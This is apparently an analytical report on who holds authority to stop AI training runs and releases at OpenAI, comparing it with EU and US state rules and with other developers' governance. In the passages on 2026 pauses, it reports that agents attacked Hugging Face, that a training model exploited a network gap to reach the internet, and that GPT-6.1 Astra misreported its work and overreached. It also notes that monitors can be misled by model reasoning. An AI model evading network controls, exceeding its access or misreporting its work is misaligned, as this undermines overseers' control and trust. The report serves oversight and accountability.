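The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and could settle on a recommendation that most of the other members oppose. The choice of chair may therefore matter more than the choice of members. The appendix calls for a "diversity of perspectives" but sets no qualifications or minimum number of members, and doesn't require anyone to come from outside the research or product teams. It also gives no grounds for removing a member before the year is up.

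OpenAI did not name the members in the framework. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had chaired the group for two months. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

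It is unclear whether Agarwal was still chair when she left, because a one-year term that began in early 2025 would have ended before then. OpenAI does not seem to have named a successor. The SAG is meant to oversee the framework with the leader of the safety organisation, who was Heidecke. If Agarwal was still chair, the SAG and the safety organisation lost their leaders in the same month, while OpenAI was dealing with its models' attack on Hugging Face.

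### What the group sees and what it can recommend

Before a deployment, staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers. They record the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The SAG uses the report to decide whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. If the evidence is insufficient, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

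If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also assesses a Safeguards Report. This describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work, the remaining risk and any notable gaps in the information. Members may also seek independent expert opinions. They consider the risk that other companies' models already pose.

The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release. A finding of inadequate safeguards amounts to advice against the release as planned, but no option is simply to recommend abandoning a model. The SAG is also supposed to keep its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. This is an understandable aim for a company, but it gives members a reason to look for a smaller remedy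 when the right advice is to stop.

Much of what reaches the group comes from safety team staff, who ultimately work for the same leadership. The group's right to commission deep dives and outside opinions is therefore important, because it means members don't have to accept a report they doubt.

### Who can reject the group's advice

The chief executive or his delegate can choose the advisers, overrule them and decline to reappoint them. Only the board can reverse his decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

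The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its appendix lets leadership accept "any residual risks", so in practice the safeguards are sufficient when the chief executive accepts them. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest form of this criticism. The criticism is fair if "guarantee" means something that binds the person in charge. It would be too strong as a claim about what OpenAI does, since the company has held back models and delayed training.

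The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a firmer rule. OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But the framework refers readers back to the same appendix for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

OpenAI's rule on competitors is also looser than Anthropic's about who must approve its use. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other company. Anthropic's policy has no exact counterpart to the last condition. But Anthropic's board and trustees must approve any heavy reliance on a comparison with competitors,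 whereas under OpenAI's framework the chief executive decides, as usual.

Disclosure is a modest check. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. An employee could therefore find out that leadership had overruled the group. The appendix does not require leadership to tell the board's committee when this happens. Adding a requirement to tell the committee, with reasons, would take very little effort and would make it easier for the board to use its power to reverse a decision.

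### Whether the rewriting of the framework changed this

Much of the framework that OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026 dates from 2023. The changes that Free Press Journal lists are stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards, tougher protections when OpenAI scales up the later stages of training, and more computing power for studying how models reason. None of them changes how the SAG is appointed or the chief executive's power to reject its advice.

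OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the framework by early December. In 2025 it wrote that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But when it gave Astra that rating on 1 September, it still linked to the 2025 text as the framework it was applying.

In November OpenAI still mentioned the SAG, saying that staff may review their safety determinations with it, under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee. "May" sounds weaker than the 2025 rules, under which every covered deployment goes to the group, but it could also be loose drafting in a general article. Until the new framework comes out, the 2025 appendix is the best guide to who decides.

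### Earlier influence or less distance

Chen defended the July merger by arguing that safety work should be part of model development, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In his memo, which Zeff quotes, he added that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, and that this made safety harder to coordinate than ever.

The Hugging Face attack and Astra's Critical rating support his view to some extent, because in both cases a safety department that first saw the model shortly before launch would have been too late. Safety staff who work alongside researchers also hear about problems sooner and can ask for changes while they are still easy to make.

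Glaese's conduct in August is some evidence that one person can run both research and safety without favouring research. Some training runs did not yet meet OpenAI's new safety requirements, and she said that however long it took to meet them, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Researchers may take such an instruction better from their own vice president than from another department. But it was easy to be strict at the time, because OpenAI had just suffered a very public embarrassment and its chief scientist was also speaking of urgency.

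The chain of command is one argument against the merger. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* points out that Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen. If Jain opposes a launch, her objection normally passes through two executives who are responsible for the research behind the model. Either of them might soften it, perhaps with good intentions. The shorter release cycles that Chen cites are a reason to coordinate better, but they also create pressure that a reviewer outside research would be freer to resist.

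Critics may, however, exaggerate how much independence OpenAI gave up, because Heidecke's department may not have been very independent of research before the change. Stan observes that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

Chen's argument works well for the people who build safeguards and watch over training, but less well for those who judge whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer could put the first group inside research and keep the second outside it. At OpenAI, the SAG could be that second group, since the chief executive appoints it separately from the safety teams. Whether it is independent of research in practice depends on its members. The merger has weakened the review of releases as well if most of them work for Glaese, but it matters much less if they come from security, law and policy.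 OpenAI could show which is true by publishing their names and positions.

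## OpenAI's 2026 pauses and the people who could order them

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a release planned for October. Formally, the chief executive makes the final decision within the company and the board can overrule him, but OpenAI's own accounts of the pauses mostly say "we" rather than identifying who decided.

The pauses began after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 20 July the company shut down a service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

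### The August pause

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities as the two reasons for slowing down.

The second reason may have had little to do with the two-week pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the pause to July, and The Next Web places it before OpenAI's finding about Astra on 7 August. If they are right, the attack caused the pause, and the finding led to further restrictions on Astra.

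It is not publicly known who first asked for the pause or who ordered it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, explaining the new controls. Both probably had a large part in the decision, but their comments to reporters don't establish that either of them made it.

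OpenAI says its stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company's largest planned training run remained on hold.

However, the company kept its computers busy with other models. The Next Web reports that in the week after 7 August, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. A chief executive will find a restriction much easier to accept if the chips can be used for something else in the meantime. The total doesn't show the full effect on a developer, though, because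 a delay to its most advanced model hurts it more than the same delay to an older one.

### The September pause

On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. Its task was to use clues to identify the person behind a blog post, searching only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls that let it query a public chatbot. It tested the gap by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

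An automated monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard reports that this led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

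This is probably the most informative of the three episodes, because it shows how working staff used their own authority to stop a run. OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts a month earlier, and a model reaching the live internet surely deserved such an alert, but the staff took about five times that long to stop the run. There is no report that anyone told them to let it continue or that they feared for their jobs. They seem to have been unsure what was supposed to happen, and job security would not have resolved that uncertainty.

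The company then paused all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and attacked its own defences again. It also abandoned the model that had caused the incident. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

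Reports disagree about how long the wider pause lasted. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which fits a start on 20 September. But Condon reports that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI said it first stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. The wider pause may therefore have lasted only about six days.

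OpenAI said it paused because of the breach on 20 September, but if it waited until the 25th, embarrassment over the government websites may have helped persuade its leaders. As in August, it is unclear who made the decision. There is no public figure for the pause's cost, and the only known loss is one model's training. OpenAI told Condon that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

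On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. During internal testing, researchers had raised concerns about its honesty and overreach, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was a matter of judgement, since the model had also improved in some ways. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that there was a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult. The model was less lazy than earlier ones, but someone had to decide that this did not make up for its faults. The reports do not make clear whether Jain made that decision, recommended it or only explained it.

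Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay, while the Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. Both are partly right, because the company gave up this version but hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later ones. OpenAI lost a launch planned for October, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). The financial cost is not known. Customers could still use the recently released GPT-6 Astra.

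The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference. A cynic might say the company wanted to look responsible at the White House, but the timing was also awkward because Altman was about to address the people who would have built products on the cancelled model.

### Who signs a safety case

On the same day, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. They would require senior leaders to approve the case for a run, and thezvi lists these leaders as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If a run needs all three signatures, any one of these leaders can stop it by refusing to sign. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.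 They would therefore not have applied to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra's release.

The guidelines also provide for recorded dissent, partly through "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. A leader who approves a run despite a written warning can't easily claim later that nobody foresaw the problem. In the earlier illustration, this raises R, what the approver stands to lose if harm occurs. A written warning may also put its author at risk, and staff who remember the disputed dismissals of that autumn may hesitate to record their doubts.

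More serious incidents are supposed to go higher up the company. thezvi would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This seems sensible, since senior people would otherwise hear mostly about safeguards failing and much less about what the models tried to do.

The three signatories have different jobs but are not very independent of one another. The research lead presumably wants the run to go ahead. The head of safety is probably Jain, who since the July reorganisation has reported to the chief research officer through Glaese. The chief scientist has a large stake in the company's research succeeding. thezvi would ideally add the board and members of the technical staff, so that approval is not concentrated at one level of management.

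Suppose each of three signatories misses a serious flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that in 20% of cases the flaw doesn't appear in the documents they read, so nobody can catch it, and that each signatory independently misses one in eight of the remaining flaws. Each still misses 30% of flaws overall, but all three now miss the same flaw about 20% of the time. Adding a fourth signatory who reads the same documents would hardly change that.

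The breach on 20 September came from a flaw of this sort. OpenAI's safety case for the run, quoted by Business Standard, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the assumption about the internet was false. Another executive reading the document would probably have believed it too, but an engineer who tried to break out of the system might have found a way out.

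Having three senior leaders sign still has advantages. They understand the models and can act immediately, and they may be less eager to proceed than their titles suggest. Pachocki, for instance, was one of 22 experts who called on governments to place auditors inside AI companies, PYMNTS reports. Each leader is also less able to assume somebody else has checked when all three have to sign.

### Who can stop a run through Control Room

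CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop through Control Room, the 35-second shutdown system OpenAI announced in November. The underlying program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. It is less clear whether any researcher can stop a colleague's job, or who can allow a stopped job to restart.

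Control Room also links the power to stop jobs with the power to approve them. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Whoever approves the case therefore helps decide whether the job can begin. The system covers research, and OpenAI has separate ways to take down models that customers use.

The monitor is an AI model, according to The Insider. Unlike the officer, it can't be deterred by the threat of dismissal, but people choose how sensitive it is and can presumably change the setting. It can also be wrong, because monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Pachocki said that OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

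The failed automatic stop in September would probably have mattered much less if Control Room had been in place. Control Room doesn't settle what a responder should do when an alert is ambiguous, and uncertainty about that may have caused much of the delay. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used Control Room to stop a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

### The Safety and Security Committee

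The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the strongest formal power to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told Route Fifty in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the committee's role would include the right to control safety procedures and halt the release of models. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, however, leadership makes the decision and the committee oversees it, so it seems that the committee can halt a release but does not have to approve one before it goes ahead.

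The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's newest member, Paul Christiano, joined the board in September 2026 to serve on the committee. His appointment looks discretionary, since there is no sign of an open competition for the seat.

Christiano was a good choice for OpenAI's board by most standards. He helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether models could threaten their makers. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he knew the company but had been away for five years. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put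 that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A board that wanted only pliable members would be unlikely to have picked him, and his case shows that a board with discretion over appointments can choose a critic.

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed OpenAI's change of corporate structure in October 2025, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI had a year to comply. If it has, Kolter does not sit on the company's board and does not owe its shareholders a director's duties.

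Under this rule, at least one other director on the committee has the same protection, but the remaining members do not. A person who sits on both boards could have to review a launch that she had welcomed as a company director. Christiano attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. That seems a reasonable compromise, because he can hear the company's plans without being responsible for them.

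The Foundation keeps control of the company under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*, and OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of major governance changes. A committee that met resistance from the company could therefore ask the rest of the Foundation's board to replace the company's directors, although overlap between the two boards would make this harder.

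The two states secured 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which has been critical of the restructuring, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. A director who votes to stop a profitable launch can point to this rule if investors complain. But somebody must first classify the decision as one about safety. Altman described the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as normal business, and a chief executive who described a risky launch the same way might keep the rule from applying.

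It is hard to tell whether the committee used its power in 2026. Beaumont, CBS News and PYMNTS all attribute the GPT-6.1 Astra decision to the company and do not mention the committee, though it may have been involved privately. As of 11 September, Сизов reports, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of them. Some discretion is normal for a board member, but his silence leaves outsiders, and any employee wondering whether to take a concern to him, with little idea how he would respond. The three dismissed researchers addressed their open letter to the committee, among others, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

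### What outside assessors can check

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will examine its safety work from within. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking at whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
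- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these projects covers who approved a release or whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments. The closest is a second study that Transluce hopes to carry out in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

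OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those models caused the trouble in July.

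In September Altman had promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. thezvi welcomes the new agreements but argues that they fall well short of that promise because the projects are brief and the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and are limited in whom they may talk to. The three dismissed researchers agree. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors in his last week negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so the terms may improve.

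### Whether the authority worked or the leaders were willing

On a favourable reading, the system worked. Researchers and monitors noticed problems, and their warnings reached people who had the power to stop two rounds of training and a release, and did so. OpenAI accepted delays, and in at least the last case it acted before the model had done any known damage outside the company. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, called the GPT-6.1 Astra decision "great news" in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

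On a sceptical reading, OpenAI's leaders paused when it suited them. Both pauses followed serious security failures, the first of which was a public scandal. Most of the computing power freed by the restrictions on Astra went to other models, and GPT-6.1 Astra had faults that customers would have disliked. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions but "neither is stopping". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued that rushing from one launch to the next leaves the company too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

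The sceptics are more convincing about authority. The three decisions are decent evidence that OpenAI's leaders will listen to bad news, at least after a frightening summer. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could have stopped a leader who refused to listen, because there is no public sign that Altman opposed any of them. But a strong veto can work without anyone using it. A chief executive who expects the committee to block a launch may cancel it himself, and outsiders would see the same thing they saw in September.

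Barez welcomed the cancellation. He also wanted a way to find out how companies reach such decisions, and independent oversight so that safety does not depend on a voluntary process. Responding to the same news, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield went further and called for enforceable limits set by governments.

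## What laws require, and how Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI assign the decision

By late 2026 the European Union, California and New York had adopted rules on how frontier developers organise their safety decisions. These rules require a developer to allocate responsibility for risk or describe its internal governance, but the developer still chooses who can stop a release. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI assign that power differently, and their published documents often leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

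### The European Union's four roles

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties, for instance by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

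In the Code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides responsibility for "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, among four roles.

| Role | What the holder does | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
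| Support and monitoring | Supports and monitors that work, and conducts risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Reports to the board or an independent body on whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

A company that fills the roles as shown in the right-hand column counts as having complied. To qualify, it must separate monitoring from research and product work. A company could instead give both jobs to one executive, but it would have to persuade the regulator that this suited its structure. Small and medium-sized companies qualify if one person in management has the monitoring task.

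The heads of research and product remain responsible for the risk, presumably because they can change how staff build a model, and someone else checks them. If Jared Kaplan is still both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic could not stay on the safe route with him as its monitoring executive. OpenAI would have the same problem with Mia Glaese, its vice president of both research and safety.

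None of the four roles comes with a veto. A company that signs the Code commits to base decisions to proceed on whether the systemic risks are acceptable, but it may decide who makes that judgement. It also sets the approvals that a risk framework or model report needs to count as "confirmed". The company does not need the consent of the EU's AI Office to release a model, although the office can act against a bad release. The company must give the office its report on the model by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first.

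The Code is firmer on resources. A company's management must ensure that people with risk responsibilities get enough staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". An officer who can't run her own tests, or who hears only what the product team chooses to tell her, could cite this clause. The Code has much less on expertise. The executives who own the risks must be "suitable", but the Code lists no qualifications for any of the four roles.

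It also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including incentives and "sufficient independence" for risk staff, and no retaliation against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. These are examples of good practice, so a company could comply without adopting every one.

The experts who led the drafting of the chapter were firmer about recruitment, but they were discussing the regulator's staff. In a statement published with the chapter, they urged the AI Office to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which had in-house headhunters, unusually high pay for a government body and a much faster hiring process. They thought an ordinary recruitment process would lose the best people. Developers recruit from the same small pool, although they can pay more. Headhunting works with either way of choosing, since a company can approach people privately and still judge them all against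 stated criteria.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500m that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, two of which concern the people who can stop or approve a release. One is how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The other is its "internal governance practices" for making sure that staff carry out the framework.

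A developer could satisfy this requirement with a paragraph about a committee, because the statute doesn't require a named officer. But the company must comply with its own framework, which gives its voluntary promises some legal force. If the framework requires an officer's consent before a release, a chief executive who goes ahead without it breaks the law. The state's attorney general can then seek a penalty of up to $1m per violation. That is very little for companies of this size, though a public lawsuit might worry them more.

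A developer can get around this by changing its framework, because it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. A chief executive could therefore remove the officer's veto first and explain the change afterwards, if the company's own rules on amendments allowed it.

SB 53 is more useful on protection from dismissal. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which would include almost anyone in a safety veto post. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for giving certain information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

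The last of these matters most for an officer who wants to refuse a release. Silently withholding her signature may not count as a disclosure, but if she writes to the chief executive to explain why the release is dangerous, she has given information to someone with authority over her, so she would be wise to put every refusal in writing.

If she is dismissed and sues, she first has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so. If she wins, she can recover her legal fees.

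The protection applies only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An officer who had blocked GPT-6.1 Astra because it misreported its own work would probably not have qualified. In the earlier illustration, SB 53 lowers q for the gravest objections but does little for ordinary ones. The protection would probably also be harder to use if a reorganisation abolished her post, because the company could cite business reasons.

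### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists nearly the same subjects as California's SB 53, including internal governance practices. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each one, which is slightly stricter than California's wording. Penalties can reach $3m for repeat violations.

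New York will also require each large developer to file the names of three contacts, who must receive inquiries from officials. The contacts need no authority over models, so a company could name its lawyers.

An early New York State Senate draft from 2025 came closer to creating a responsible post by requiring developers to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The final act omits that duty and has no counterpart to California's protection for safety staff, although a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules on reporting and publication.

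Neither state's law nor the EU's Code specifies how a company must select the person who can stop a release, what qualifications that person needs, or how long their term should be. None of them gives that person general protection from dismissal. SB 53 comes closest by banning retaliation, but the ban covers the person's disclosures, not their tenure.

### Stricter rules for outsiders

Lawmakers have been much more specific about outside auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that California enacted in September 2026. Auditors who check compliance with state law will have to register from 2029. They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would be expected to impair their objectivity, or assess their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone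 to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility for its subject at the audited company. Developers don't have to commission an audit, but having one can reduce their legal liability.

In November a panel of four experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state go further by licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those who lost their independence or lacked technical expertise, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that AI companies would no longer hire their own. A month earlier, Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers.

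If the state assigned auditors, it would remove much of that pressure. But officials would then have to choose well, and they may know less than the developers about which auditors are good. Licensing might help, because officials would be choosing among people who had already met a standard.

None of the panel's recommendations is law yet. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel would require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A safety officer whose chief executive had ignored her could then turn to an authority outside the company that can order a halt when the company refuses to act. The panel also wanted to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would help an officer who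 speaks up after losing her job.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, these evaluators would not depend on an invitation that the company could withdraw. Whether they could stop anything would depend on the powers they were given.

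### Google DeepMind

A committee at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, approves the release of a model. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) calls this committee the Launch Review forum. Applications built on a model go through separate reviews, so people who had no part in approving the model can object before it reaches a product.

Google does not appear to have published who sits on the forum, who appoints its members or whether they are also responsible for the models they review. It is also unclear whether one member can block a release or the forum decides by majority. If the members come mostly from research and product teams, the forum is closer to the EU's risk ownership role than to its monitoring role.

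The AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council is above the launch forums, and its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. This council is the most obvious candidate for the EU's oversight role, and having directors on it is an advantage. But managers on the council may oversee their own work, and the directors may find it awkward to criticise them in person.

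Google DeepMind formerly sent plans for responding to dangerous capabilities to a different set of councils, including its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares developers' arrangements with the EU Code. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind gave a safety role to a founder with a senior scientific job. Shane Legg, the company's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025.

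Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new section on governance thin. It also objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. This matters more because outsiders don't know whose judgement it is.

### Microsoft

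*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the frameworks of twelve companies, including Microsoft. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, staff assess a model before and after adding safeguards and send the results up with a recommendation on deployment. The executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision.

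This is clearer than Google's arrangement in one respect, because the decision belongs to executives whose responsibilities include governance. On paper, it could meet the EU's condition that the monitoring executive should not run research or products. Whether it does in practice depends on the executives' other duties, and the framework identifies them only by function. They can also delegate the decision, and the text doesn't rule out delegating it to someone close to the product.

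Microsoft's framework has no separate procedure for appointing these officers, so presumably the chief executive chooses them as he would any other senior manager. The framework is subject to the company's internal audit and board oversight. Of the four companies, Microsoft probably comes closest to having all four of the EU's roles, partly because it is an old public company that already had auditors and board committees for other reasons.

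### Meta

Meta gives the decision to a "leadership team". In the July 2025 version of its framework, which the Future of Life Institute examined, research and product teams review the results of a risk assessment, and a multidisciplinary group joins them as needed. The leadership team can then approve the release, halt it or require more tests.

The institute could not establish who belonged to this team. It lists the same team under both decision-making and oversight, which suggests that no separate body checked the decision. It also found no audit function and no mention of channels for reporting concerns. The multidisciplinary group might have done some of the EU's monitoring work, but reviewers who attend only when needed rely on someone else to decide when to involve them.

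Meta refused to sign the EU's Code, according to the website GPAI Safeguards. It still has to comply with the AI Act, but it has not promised to divide responsibility as the Code describes. A large company may have good reasons for keeping launch decisions with a few senior leaders, who can weigh safety against other concerns and be held responsible for mistakes. But it is harder to hold them responsible if nobody outside the company knows who they are.

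Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have since updated their frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the new frameworks were fuller than the old ones but sometimes still lacked "clear decision authority" and genuinely independent audits.

### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used "risk owners" in its framework of August 2025. Each was responsible for reducing particular risks, which corresponds fairly well to the EU's ownership role. The Future of Life Institute could find nobody in the other three roles. xAI had no body to monitor how it managed risk, no oversight body and no audit function.

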